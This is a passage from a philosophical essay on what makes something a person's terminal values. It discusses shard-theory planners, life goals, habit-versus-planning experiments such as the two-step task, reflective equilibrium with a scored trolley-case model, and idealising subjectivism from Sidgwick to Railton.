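If she treats the fear as a value, the trip scores 5 + 3 − 9 = −1, and she stays at home. If she treats it as a fault to remove, she leaves it out of the sum. The trip then scores 5 + 3 = 8, so she goes, perhaps after seeing a therapist for it. Her feelings are the same in both cases, but in the first she reads "I panic when I see a spider" as "I value being away from spiders".

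Perhaps she should choose the reading that is best for her shards overall. Ruthenis says that the planner may create or destroy shards for the good of the rest. Her best available plan is worth 2 if the fear counts and 8 if it doesn't, so by this rule she should get rid of the fear. But the same reasoning seems to justify removing any attachment that gets in the way. For example, a man whose love for his sick mother keeps him from taking a job abroad could raise his score by ceasing to love her.

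Ruthenis answers that the man can foresee leaving his mother on her own if he stopped loving her, and his present love gives him a reason to avoid that. A crippling fear of spiders usually gives a person no such reason to keep it. This is a sensible way to distinguish the love from the fear, but it changes the account. The fear doesn't count as a value because the person doesn't value having it, which is a fact about what she endorses as well as about what her planning serves.

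### Where the weights come from

The camping example also doesn't explain where its numbers come from. In *Value Formation*, a follow-up to the original post, Ruthenis gives each learned disposition an activation strength, which rises as the world moves further from the state the disposition favours. The planner adds up these strengths and tries to keep the expected total low. The strengths come from past learning and need not share a scale. One disposition might range from 0 to 10 and another from 30 to 500, so the weaker one would lose whenever they conflict.

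This can change the camper's choice. Suppose her fear is measured on a scale twice as long as the one for friendship and adventure. Converted to their scale, the −9 becomes −4.5, so the trip scores 3.5 and beats staying at home, even though the fear still counts as a value. The trip wins whenever the fear takes away less than 6 on that scale.

If the planner accepts the raw strengths, a phobia or an addiction can outweigh a friendship simply because its signals are more intense. If the planner corrects them, it needs a standard, and that standard then largely determines what the person values. Past reward can explain why a signal is strong, but not how much the signal *should* count.

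*Value Formation* also describes how a planner might simplify its list of goals. A vain man who grew up rich liked expensive cars and silk pillows as a child. On reflection, he concludes that he really values things that signify high status. From then on, he would happily exchange the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne. The new goal is about as strong as the old ones combined. If this is right, planning can turn terminal values into instrumental ones, because he used to want the cars for their own sake and now wants them as signs of status.

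The order in which someone has experiences can affect what she comes to value. Someone who enjoys pictures of spiders and facts about them, but rarely meets one, may conclude that she likes spiders. If she then moves to a country full of them and is terrified, she may decide that she likes them from a distance, or she may suppress the fear. If she had felt all three reactions equally from the start, she might have decided that spiders are quite interesting but too frightening.

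### Life goals and planning mode

In Ruthenis's account, the planner always works for the shards, but Lukas Gloor, who writes about ethics as an anti-realist, thinks planning can become more independent of its origins. Gloor defines a life goal as "a terminal objective toward which someone has successfully adopted an optimizing mindset". A person with this mindset tries to prevent the objective from changing, cares about it in every part of her life and looks for more efficient ways to pursue it. The word "successfully" excludes people who mainly want to believe they care about something while subconsciously pursuing other needs.

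A life plan is an objective that someone pursues without this mindset, usually because it meets her needs. A career in academia, for example, may satisfy her need for status and her intellectual curiosity. Another of Gloor's examples is a doctor who cares a great deal about saving lives at the hospital but never considers how to save more over a whole career or by giving money to reduce global poverty. People can usually see a change of life plan as part of their personal development, whereas someone who has lost a life goal may say that her past self feels like a different person.

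Life goals and life plans grow out of the same needs. A student might take up a cause partly because the people she admires support it. If the cause becomes a life goal, she learns to distinguish succeeding at it from satisfying the needs that first drew her in, and the planning part of her mind comes to identify with the cause more than with those needs. She might then keep working for it after it has stopped bringing her admiration. Her needs don't disappear, though, and if she neglects them for long enough, she may burn out and abandon the goal.

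Gloor thinks people choose life goals in "planning mode", which they also use for much smaller decisions. Suppose someone is choosing between a weekend of skiing and a weekend at home. She pictures the warmth and ease of staying in, and also the worry that she is missing out. Then she pictures the slopes, the cold and the queues. She may already know which weekend would be more pleasant, but she still has to decide whether comfort matters more to her than leading an active life. She redescribes the options until one seems right, so that "warm and cosy" becomes "lazy and boring", or being cold and tired becomes a chance to build resilience.

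People who choose a life goal this way pick the future they feel most satisfied to commit themselves to now, which isn't necessarily the one in which they expect to be happiest. Gloor adds that whether a motivational pull is a bias or a fundamental value isn't fixed in advance, because it depends on the person's other motivations and on how she sees herself. On this constitutive view of planning, the camper need not be looking for the one correct interpretation of her fear, because she partly makes it a value or a fault by deciding what kind of person to be. Gloor acknowledges the danger that the ability to redescribe options, which helps people stick to their values, also helps them rationalise.

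A reader questioned whether someone with a life goal must guard it against change. She might be happy to change it after falling in love and having many honest conversations with her partner. Gloor accepted the point and suggested asking which ways of changing their preferences people endorse.

The definition also begins with "a terminal objective", so it can't explain what makes an objective terminal. The best candidate explanation is that the planning part of the mind identifies with the objective. But Gloor says that life goals are optional, and a father with no life goals may still want his daughter to be happy for her own sake. Life goals therefore look like one demanding kind of terminal value, and people can have others.

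### Planners in philosophy and economics

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention is more than a strong desire. Someone who intends to fly to Boston tomorrow normally stops considering whether to go, starts working out how to get to the airport, and turns down invitations that would clash with the flight. He later connected valuing something with having a policy of giving it weight in one's deliberations. This suggests a different answer to the question about weights, since the camper could have a policy of giving her fear no weight, however intense it was. We would still need to know what makes that policy her own and not one she has merely picked up from other people.

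In 1981, the economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin explained self-control by modelling a person as a farsighted planner and a series of "doers", each of whom cares only about the present. The planner cares about how well the doers fare over a lifetime, and restrains them with rules or by changing their incentives. This would explain why people put money into Christmas clubs, savings accounts that paid little interest and made it hard to withdraw the money before December. Like Ruthenis's planner, this one has no separate interests. But Thaler and Shefrin wanted to explain saving and spending, and their model works whether or not anything in the brain corresponds to the planner.

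### Habit and planning in the laboratory

Psychologists use a test called outcome devaluation to find out whether an animal acts with an outcome in mind. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson taught rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, away from the lever, they made some of the rats ill after they ate the pellets. When these rats got the lever back, they pressed it less than rats that still liked the pellets. The lever delivered no pellets during this test, so the rats could not have learned from it that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They must have combined two things they already knew, that the lever brought pellets and that pellets were now unpleasant.

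Psychologists call such behaviour goal-directed. Adams later found that rats with much more training kept pressing even after the pellets had lost their value. Their pressing had become a habit, which depends on past reward rather than on what the animal now wants.

Computational neuroscientists usually describe the difference as one between two kinds of reinforcement learning. *Model-free* learning strengthens actions that led to reward, without representing how they led to it. *Model-based* learning builds a model of what leads to what and uses it to predict the likely results of each action. *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the two-step task, which was designed to measure both in people.

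Seventeen volunteers each completed about 200 trials. On every trial they first chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to its own second screen 70% of the time and to the other symbol's screen 30% of the time. On the second screen they chose again between two options, each with some chance of paying money. These chances drifted slowly so that people had to keep learning.

The most informative trials are those on which a rare transition leads to a win. Suppose symbol A usually leads to a pink screen and symbol B to a blue one, and that the player thinks each screen offers a 40% chance of winning. She chooses A, lands on the blue screen against the odds and wins, so she raises her estimate for blue to 60%. If she plans with a model, she now compares:

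- value of A = 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46
- value of B = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54

She should therefore switch to B, which is the better way to reach the blue screen. A model-free learner would be more likely to choose A again, because A came before a win.

The volunteers' choices showed both patterns. When Daw and colleagues fitted a model that mixed the two strategies, the median weight was 61% model-free and 39% model-based. Individuals varied, and only seven of the 17 clearly showed both patterns.

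The brain scans showed that signals in the ventral striatum, an area deep in the brain that responds to unexpected rewards, reflected both kinds of prediction, in proportions that matched each person's choices. This was surprising because many researchers had thought these signals came from a purely model-free system. The result is a reason to doubt that the two systems are separate, even though the best-known measure of them comes from the same experiment.

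### Doubts about the two systems

Later work raised doubts about the behavioural results as well. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* describes how researchers with results they couldn't explain suspected that their volunteers had misunderstood the task. They rewrote the instructions as a story about causes and effects in a physical system, and to their surprise, all evidence of model-free learning disappeared. *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Hare and Feher da Silva, 2020) also showed that someone who plans with a wrong model of the task can appear to be partly planning and partly acting from habit, and that many participants did misunderstand the task in important ways.

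Castro-Rodrigues and Akam (2022) took the opposite approach, telling people almost nothing about how a simplified version of the task worked. At first, the 67 healthy volunteers in the main version tended to repeat choices that had been rewarded. After three sessions of 300 trials, only ten were detectably planning. When the experimenters explained the task, planning increased strongly. They also tested whether people's early choices could be explained by planning with incorrect models of the task, but these models fitted worse than the standard account. Apparent model-free learning therefore doesn't seem to be just planning by people who misunderstood the task.

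Their volunteers' reaction times suggest that there may be more than two systems. Even in the first session, people responded in about 399 milliseconds after a common transition and 514 after a rare one. They had learned which screen to expect and were getting ready for it, although their choices did not yet reflect this knowledge.

Other studies give reasons to doubt that the 61–39 split is fixed. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original task gave people little incentive to plan. According to *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, planning can also alter the stored values that habits draw on. *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?*, a 2026 review, cites several studies in which people who kept responding for a devalued outcome also planned less in the two-step task, so apparently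 strong habits may partly reflect weak planning.

There is good evidence that people and rats can choose an action by predicting its results, and that they don't always do so. The evidence for a single planner with clear boundaries is much weaker. This doesn't refute Ruthenis's account, which allows the planner to be a coalition of shards, but the looser the coalition, the less clear it is what a person would be if she were identical to it.

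Even if the planning system were perfectly distinct, it would not have to be the self. In the two-step task, planning and habit are two ways of getting the same money, so we can't learn from the results which ends are a person's own. A rat that stops pressing a lever for pellets that made it ill is also planning, but few people would conclude that the rat is its planning system. Planning can also serve an addiction. In *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, a 2025 study, people with more severe alcohol problems did not plan significantly less in the two-step task than people with milder ones.

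Something also has to determine when a person plans. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, link this to the demands of the environment. Ruthenis accepts that people often act on autopilot and that other shards sometimes overrule the planner. If a mother comforts her crying child before she has time to think, it would be odd to say that the act wasn't really hers. These experiments don't address whether planning has special authority when it conflicts with an urge.

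### The doctor's plans

On Ruthenis's account, the three candidates matter only through the doctor's shards. Medicine is a strong candidate because she loves the work and it probably satisfies many shards at once. The strangers' welfare counts if the argument she read engaged some of her shards. If it did not, her planner may have adopted a neat theory that misrepresents them, which Ruthenis thinks happens often.

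Whether a smoker keeps smoking depends on how she interprets her craving. *Value Formation* considers a desire to smoke that conflicts with a desire to be healthy, and suggests identifying the desires behind the craving. She may find that she wanted a way to relax under stress and a way to feel cool, and a stylish fidget toy might serve both. The planning part of her mind would then keep relaxation as a goal without pursuing cigarettes. But if it weighed each desire only by the strength of its signal, a severe enough craving could still outweigh her desire to be healthy.

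On Gloor's account, if she cares about patients only while she is at work, medicine is a life plan rather than a life goal, however much she loves it. She already goes beyond the doctor in Gloor's example by giving away a tenth of her income. The strangers' welfare would be a life goal if she also looked for charities that do more with the money and tried to make sure that she would still care in ten years' time, but not if she set up the monthly payment once and has hardly thought about it since.

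## Values as what a person would hold in reflective equilibrium

The argument that persuaded the doctor to give money to strangers probably clashed with some of her other beliefs, such as the belief that she may spend her earnings on her own family. She could have rejected the argument, given up the belief or adjusted both. If she kept adjusting her judgements and principles until they all fitted together, she would be in reflective equilibrium. Her terminal values, on this account, are whatever she would still value for its own sake then.

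### The procedure

The philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed this kind of adjustment in the 1950s as a way to justify rules of logic. He thought we should change a rule if it permits an inference we can't accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule we won't change (discussed in Millgram 2014, *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*).

John Rawls named the method of reflective equilibrium and applied it to morality in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It starts from *considered judgements*, which a person makes when she is well informed and calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for principles that explain them. Suppose she thinks that lying is always wrong, but also that she should lie to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. She could decide that she must tell the truth, or she could restrict the principle to people who have a right to the truth.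 Neither the judgement nor the principle automatically takes priority.

Rawls's conditions suit questions of justice better than questions about a person's own values. A doctor benefits from practising medicine, so if she left out every judgement from which she stood to gain, she might leave out her love of the work.

Rawls also let people leave out judgements they have little confidence in. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, argues that this is a mistake. Suppose two principles each imply a verdict on the same ten cases. Someone hesitantly agrees with all ten verdicts of the first principle and is certain of only one verdict of the second. If she discards her hesitant judgements, she will choose the second principle, because only it matches a judgement she has left, even though the first may well describe her outlook better. By the same reasoning, someone with many mild attachments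 and one strong conviction shouldn't assume that only the conviction counts.

A person reaches *narrow* reflective equilibrium when she only matches principles to her initial judgements, with minor corrections. Rawls and Norman Daniels preferred *wide* reflective equilibrium, in which she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories, such as those about psychology and personal identity.

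Daniels added that background theories need some support of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* gives the example of someone who is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and defends this conviction partly by claiming that nobody is responsible for their choices. If the conviction is her only reason for the claim, the claim gives it no extra support.

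Rawls doubted that anyone could finish considering all the relevant principles and arguments. The account therefore has to be about what a person would value if they finished, which makes it a kind of idealisation.

### From justified beliefs to values

Philosophers mostly use reflective equilibrium to justify moral beliefs. Beisbart and Brun (2024) defend this use in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* and point out that a justified belief can still be false. Someone in equilibrium could have good grounds for believing that eating meat is wrong and still be mistaken.

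The claim about values is constitutive, unlike the claim that reflective equilibrium is a good way to form moral beliefs. If a person would value animal welfare for its own sake in equilibrium, that alone makes it one of her terminal values. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other.

Reflective equilibrium can also be read evidentially, as a way for a person to discover values she already has. Rawls once called the method "a kind of psychology" and compared it to working out the grammar of a language. Millgram thinks the method makes most sense in grammar. Linguists collect native speakers' opinions about which sentences sound right, write rules that fit most of those opinions, and dismiss the rest as slips. This works because people use language to communicate, which they couldn't do if its rules were systematically at odds with the sentences they accept. Millgram argues that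 we need a similar justification wherever we use the method, and doubts that we often have one.

Part of this justification seems to carry over to values. It is hard to see how something could be among a person's deepest values if she would reject it however long she thought about it. But speakers can make mistakes in grammar because they have to coordinate with each other. A person doesn't have to coordinate her values with anyone, so it is less clear what would make one of her value judgements a mistake.

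### Street's constructivism

Sharon Street's answer is that a person's judgement is mistaken if it fails by the standards of that person's other judgements. Her theory is a form of *constructivism*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* explains, some constructivists offer a theory of which moral principles are justified, and others, including Street, offer a theory of what makes claims about reasons true. Her 2008 definition, quoted in Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, implies that a person has a reason to do something just when their judgement that they have this reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of their other judgements about reasons.

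Street also equates valuing something with judging that one has reason to promote it, so her theory is the best-developed support for the claim that a person's values are those they would hold in reflective equilibrium. Her theory allows a person to be wrong about what to value without giving anyone else the authority to correct them, because the standards they fail to meet are their own.

*Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a seminar handout, explains how the scrutiny works. Suppose someone judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, and knows that flying is the only way. Street thinks this person can't also judge, in full awareness, that she has no reason at all to board a plane. So by her own standards she has a reason to fly, and she would have one even if she didn't yet know that flying was the only way.

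Conflicts between a person's judgements are harder to resolve. Beth thinks she has conclusive reason to eat the bowl of chili in front of her, and also conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. She doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Street's solution is to follow whichever judgement is more deeply Beth's, which depends on how strongly she holds each one and how central it is to her web of judgements. By that standard, Beth should presumably leave the chili.

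The handout objects that this is a substantive assumption. Street replied that the question is about *Beth's* reasons, and that in an important sense Beth is to be identified with her strongest and most central values. The handout answers that this identification also needs a defence. Strength and centrality can also conflict, as when someone fiercely holds a conviction that has little to do with the rest of her life.

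A further objection is that a judgement about reasons can fit with everything else a person thinks and still not be true. If Anna judges that Ben has conclusive reason to go to Rome, it doesn't follow that Ben has a reason to fly there, however well the judgement fits with Anna's other views. Street also needs the premise that a person's own judgements settle what she has reason to do.

A similar claim about values is much easier to accept. Many people deny that a perfectly consistent sadist has any reason to hurt others, but few would deny that he values hurting them. So the claim about values could be true even if Street's theory of reasons is false.

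### A formal model

"Fitting together" is a vague standard. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, replaced it with a score. Their model represents a topic as N sentences, the negations of those sentences and the logical relations between them all. A person's commitments *C* are the sentences she currently accepts, and *C₀* are the ones she accepted at the start. Her theory *T* is a consistent set of principles, and its content is everything they imply, including the principles themselves. The score of her overall position is:

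Z = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness

Account measures how well the theory's content matches her commitments. Systematicity is higher when fewer principles imply more, and faithfulness is higher when she has kept more of her initial commitments. The weights α add up to 1. Each measure equals 1 − x², where x is:

- for account, the number of commitments that the theory contradicts or doesn't imply, plus 0.3 for each of its implications on which she has no view, all divided by N
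- for systematicity, the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences in the theory's content
- for faithfulness, the number of initial commitments she has dropped or reversed, divided by N

The person first keeps her commitments fixed and picks the theory that gives the highest Z. Then she keeps that theory fixed and picks the commitments that give the highest Z, and she continues to alternate in this way. If no alternative gives a higher Z, she keeps what she has. Every change therefore raises Z, so she can never return to a position she has left. Since there are only finitely many positions, she must eventually stop.

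A person is in a *full* equilibrium state if no other position has a higher Z and her theory implies all of her commitments and nothing else.

Four sentences adapted from Judith Jarvis Thomson's work on trolley cases show how this works:

1. A judge must not have an innocent person executed on a false charge, even if rioters will otherwise kill five hostages.
2. A bystander at a switch may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
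3. A bystander on a bridge must not push a fat man in front of the trolley to save the five.
4. A person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else.

Sentence 4 implies sentences 1 and 3 and the negation of sentence 2. Suppose someone starts by accepting sentences 1, 2 and 3 and has no view about sentence 4. The weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

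She first has to choose a theory. If she adopts sentence 4 as her only principle, it contradicts one of her commitments and implies one sentence on which she has no view. For account, x is then 1.3/4, so the score is 0.894. She could instead use her three verdicts as principles, which would match her commitments almost perfectly but make the theory less systematic.

| Position | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
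|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial commitments, with 4 as the theory | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| Initial commitments, with 1, 2 and 3 as the theory | 0.994 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.909 |
| Revised commitments, with 4 as the theory | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

She chooses sentence 4, since no other theory does better. She then revises her commitments to fit it, accepting sentence 4 and changing her judgement that the bystander may divert the trolley to the judgement that he may not. This slightly reduces faithfulness, but Z rises to 0.994. No further change improves Z, and she is in a full equilibrium state.

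### What the weights decide

Now suppose she cares less about a tidy theory and more about keeping her original judgements. The weight of systematicity falls to 0.05 and the weight of faithfulness rises to 0.40. Adopting sentence 4 still scores 0.942 at the first step, but using the three verdicts as her theory now scores 0.984. She keeps the judgement about the bystander, rejects sentence 4, and ends in a different full equilibrium state, even though the facts, the arguments and her starting point are the same.

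In this example, the position in which she gives up the judgement has the higher final score unless faithfulness has more than four times the weight of systematicity. But she may not reach that position even when it scores higher. If the weights are 0.55, 0.15 and 0.30, she chooses the three verdicts at the first step and stops with a score of about 0.96. She could have scored 0.98 by accepting sentence 4 and giving up the judgement about the bystander. To get there she would have to change her theory and her commitments at the same time, because changing only one of them would lower her score.

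This may not happen often. When Beisbart and colleagues simulated 500 random starting points in an example with seven sentences, 95% of the processes ended in a position with the highest possible score. But anyone who thinks that equilibrium *makes* something a person's value has to say whether her values are the ones she would end up with or the ones in the highest-scoring position.

They also have to say where the weights come from. Beisbart and colleagues consider three possibilities: the method fixes the weights, the weights vary with the topic, or each person chooses her own. If the method fixes them, two people with the same judgements have the same values even if one loves simple theories and the other distrusts them. If each person chooses, her values depend partly on her taste in theories. This has some plausibility, because a person's intellectual temperament is part of her character,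 but it is odd that whether she values a stranger's life should depend on it.

It isn't obvious that systematicity should count at all. A scientist has good reason to prefer a theory that explains a lot with a few principles, but someone who loves her niece, old maps and the sea doesn't seem to be making a mistake if no principle connects them. Rawls's later book *Political Liberalism* includes a definition of reflective equilibrium that doesn't mention principles and requires only that a person's judgements be in line with each other on due reflection. That definition seems a better model for personal values, although it removes much of the pressure to revise them. If systematicity had no weight, the person in the trolley example would keep all three of her original judgements.

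### Prejudices and bad starting points

Richard Brandt complained in 1985 that reflective equilibrium amounts to "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices" (quoted in Brun, Betz and Beisbart, *Reflective equilibrium*, 2025). The usual reply is that every judgement is open to revision and background theories can count against any of them. Beisbart and colleagues add that how conservative the method is depends on how much weight it gives to faithfulness to initial judgements. In the first version of the trolley example, this weight was small and the person reversed one of her judgements.

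Beisbart and Brun think people need to respect their starting points only enough to avoid changing the subject, which leaves room for very large revisions. Someone who ends up denying that promises have any force, for example, has changed the subject, because they no longer have a theory of promises.

That is a good reply on behalf of moral theory, but when the question is what a particular person values, faithfulness also connects the result to her. Michael DePaul defends a radical version of the method, in which someone may convert to the outlook of a Marx or a Nietzsche. After the conversion, the new values are plainly hers. But if a person's values are those she would hold in equilibrium, they were already hers before the conversion, when she found them repugnant. A more conservative version avoids this result but is more likely to preserve whatever her upbringing happened to give her.

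Peter Singer objected to relying on people's judgements because of where they come from. In 1974 he suggested that they are likely to derive from discarded religions, "warped views of sex and bodily functions" and customs that groups once needed to survive. In 2005 he applied a similar argument to trolley cases. Pushing someone to his death resembles situations that people faced throughout their evolution, whereas diverting a trolley doesn't, and Singer thought this difference had no moral importance. If he is right, the person in the first example gave up the wrong judgement and should instead have doubted her reaction to the man on the bridge.

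Defenders reply that she can use Singer's argument as a background theory and discount that reaction. Singer called a method that can accommodate any criticism in this way "close to vacuous". T. M. Scanlon largely accepted the charge, but pointed out that the method still rules out treating any class of judgements as justified, or as worthless, before reflection begins. The charge seems more serious for the claim about values. If a person may use any argument and any theory, the claim comes close to meaning that her values are whatever she would value after thinking well, and its content depends mostly on what counts as thinking well.

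Brandt also argued in 1979 that a person's firm moral convictions are no more credible than fiction until she has some independent reason to believe them. "Is one coherent set of fictions supposed to be better than another?" he asked. Knight replies that judgements a person makes without obvious distortions are at least weak evidence, and that we have no observations of right and wrong to use instead. Beisbart and Brun concede more to Brandt, accepting that coherence can increase credibility but can't create it, so some of a person's judgements must be credible to begin with.

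Brandt's question is a much weaker objection to the claim about values. Something could plausibly become a person's value because she holds to it on reflection, even though a story doesn't become true because someone believes it.

The same is true of an objection from Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath. They point out that someone's considered judgements might include the judgement that killing at random is morally required, and that he could keep it in equilibrium if he is stubborn enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the reply that he is like a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism, whose bad results don't discredit the scientific method. Whether or not this reply saves reflective equilibrium as a way to justify moral beliefs, his case causes little trouble for the claim about values, because he would be one of the people who have terrible values.

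A harder case is a woman whose parents taught her that her interests matter less than her brothers'. She has thought carefully about this view, and it fits with everything else she believes. Knight would have her consider how her upbringing shaped her views and seek out experiences that might correct its biases. His example of such an experience is a white middle-class man watching a film about the daily lives of black working-class women. Following Knight's approach could change her mind, but only if something she already accepts gives her a reason to distrust what she was taught.

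In Beisbart and Brun's discussion of the gambler's fallacy, a gambler who thinks that a run of losses makes a win more likely can learn probability theory, which gives him an independent reason to think he is wrong. The woman who defers to her brothers has no similar check, because no theory of what to value has the same standing. If she still defers to them in equilibrium, the account implies that their interests really do matter more to her than her own. Many people will find that hard to accept, but to reject it they need a standard that doesn't come from her own judgements.

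### The doctor's equilibrium

The doctor's craving for cigarettes is not a judgement that smoking is worthwhile, so it wouldn't be among the initial commitments that faithfulness protects. She may well judge that relief after a bad shift is worth having. That judgement could survive reflection, but since she also wants to be healthy, she would favour some other way to relax. A different smoker might decide, after learning all about the risks, that the pleasure is worth a shorter life. The pleasure of smoking would then be among his terminal values.

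The doctor would probably keep her interest in medicine too. In wide equilibrium, she would have to consider that she chose it to please her father. This would count against it only if she also thought that people should give up interests they acquired that way, which most people don't think.

The strangers' welfare is the least certain to be one of her terminal values. The argument she read may rest on a principle, such as the idea that people should prevent great suffering whenever they can do so without sacrificing much. Taken strictly, this probably requires her to give away much more than a tenth of her income. She might accept that and give more if she puts a lot of weight on systematicity, or limit the principle so that a tenth is enough if she puts more weight on her original judgements. The strangers' welfare could be a terminal value for her in either case. She might also reject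 the principle altogether, and then her concern for the strangers would need support from her other judgements.

Faithfulness would help to preserve this concern only if the concern was among her initial commitments. It is among them if the process starts from what she believes today, but not if the process starts from what she believed before she read the argument. The model allows either starting point, so a constitutive account has to specify which one counts.

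## Values as what an idealised version of the person would want

Another group of accounts starts from a person's wants, rather than from her judgements as reflective equilibrium does, and defines her terminal values as whatever an improved version of her would want for its own sake. For the doctor, these are the things she would want for their own sake if she knew everything about what smoking will do to her, could picture it vividly and was thinking calmly.

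The general view is *idealising subjectivism*:

X is a terminal value of person A if and only if, and because, A would have attitude F towards X in ideal conditions C.

The main versions differ in how they fill in F and C. F might be desiring something, approving of it or wishing to desire it. C might include full information, a strong imagination or freedom from panic.

### What "and because" adds

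Even someone who rejects subjectivism could accept the formula if it left out the words "and because". She might think that beauty is valuable whatever anyone feels about it, and that a fully informed person would notice its value and want more beauty. The informed person's wants would then match what is valuable without making it valuable, as a good thermometer matches the temperature of a room without warming it.

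Idealising subjectivists think something like beauty is one of a person's values *because* she would want it in ideal conditions, not the other way round. This is the constitutive reading of idealisation.

On this view, everyone could have the same values, as long as everyone would want the same things in ideal conditions and those wants explain the values. The view also allows for some horrible values. A calm, consistent and well-informed man might still want other people to suffer, and their suffering would then be one of his terminal values.

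### Why idealise at all

The simplest subjectivist view is that whatever a person wants is good for him. Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, considers the objection that people often want what they know is bad for them on the whole, such as champagne that will disagree with them. People can also want something because they don't know what it would be like. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail.

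There seem to be at least six ways in which a person's present wants can be mistaken:

1. A widower sends money every month to an orphan who writes to him. A fraudster invented the orphan.
2. A student campaigns passionately against a new airport. She would lose interest if she realised how much she wants to impress a friend in the campaign.
3. A man knows that the price of a new kitchen would pay for operations to restore several people's sight. He is going to buy the kitchen, but he would give the money away if he pictured those people clearly.
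4. A patient will die unless surgeons remove his infected leg. He is terrified and refuses, although in a calmer hour he would tell them to operate.
5. A woman prefers a holiday on the coast to one in the mountains, the mountains to the city, and the city to the coast.
6. A violinist hopes that her rival will break down on stage, and wishes that she didn't hope for it.

Only the widower's mistake is purely about means. He wants to help a child and wrongly believes his money does this. If he learned the truth, he would stop paying, but he would still value the same thing for its own sake. We can explain his mistake without imagining an idealised version of him, because the payments don't achieve what he already wants.

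The woman planning her holiday is partly making a mistake about means. If she has a ticket to the coast, she might pay £20 to exchange it for one to the city, £20 more for one to the mountains and another £20 to get the coast ticket back. She ends up with her original ticket and £60 less. If she cares about money, she has a reason to change at least one of her preferences, but she can't tell which one from the loss alone.

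The patient already knows that the operation would save his life. If he values his life more than his leg, he is failing to do what his own goal requires. But he would rank the two differently when terrified than when calm.

The man with the kitchen already knows what the operations would achieve, and the violinist has no false beliefs about her rival, so neither is making a mistake about means. To call their present wants mistaken, we have to give priority to how he would react if he imagined the patients vividly, and to her wish about her own desires.

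If the student campaigns purely to win her friend's admiration, the campaign is a means and she is wrong about which of her wants is terminal. But if wanting to impress her friend only got her started, she may now care about the airport for its own sake, like Schmidtz's surgeon, who first chose surgery because she wanted to settle on a career.

Cases like the widower's may make idealising subjectivism look better supported than it is. Everyone agrees that people can have false beliefs about what their actions will achieve. Idealising subjectivism goes further by using the idealised person to settle conflicts between the actual person's attitudes.

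### Foresight and repeated exposure to facts

Sidgwick considered the idea that a person's good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every course open to him. The idealisation covers imagination as well as knowledge. Someone drinking champagne may already know that he will feel ill tomorrow, but on this view, whether the champagne is part of his good depends on whether he would still want it if tomorrow's nausea were as real to him as tonight's pleasure.

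Sidgwick did not think that this captured everything people mean by "good", because they also think that they rationally ought to seek their good. He also deliberately considered only what a person wants for himself, but an account of terminal values must include what he wants for others.

Richard Brandt complained that reflective equilibrium only reshuffles people's prejudices. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he set out a test of desires that was meant to use only facts and logic. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. A smoker might picture a diseased lung whenever she reaches for a cigarette. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive this process and irrational otherwise.

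Brandt called the process *cognitive psychotherapy*, but he left out much of what happens in real therapy. The person must not be swayed by a therapist's prestige, words such as "good" and "bad", rewards and punishments, or artificially induced relaxation. Brandt excluded these because they could bring in someone else's values. He then proposed replacing talk of what is good with talk of what people would rationally desire.

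The main difficulty is that people learn some desires so early and so firmly that learning the facts does not change those desires. Brandt accepted that these desires count as rational. Sennett objects that an alcoholic may lose his family, his job and his friends, understand exactly why, and still have a desire to drink that is rational on Brandt's definition.

Sennett suggests dividing desires into three groups instead of two: irrational desires, which learning the facts would weaken; rational desires, which it would create or strengthen; and desires that are neither, which it would leave unchanged. This also seems a better starting point for an account of values. If the alcoholic wants to drink even after learning the facts, his desire doesn't depend on ignorance, but he may still not value drinking.

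Brandt tried to keep the test realistic by saying that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection would *actually* diminish it. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that the word "actually" achieves nothing, because the reflection is still hypothetical. This objection seems too quick. Whether a glass would break if dropped is also a hypothetical question, but the answer depends on the real structure of the glass. Brandt can likewise say that whether reflection would diminish a desire depends on the real structure of the person's brain. A drawback of his test is that two people with the same knowledge and the same regrets about drinking could differ in what they rationally desire, merely because one of them has a more stubborn habit.

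### Why Railton asks for advice

In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, while clear liquids would soon help.

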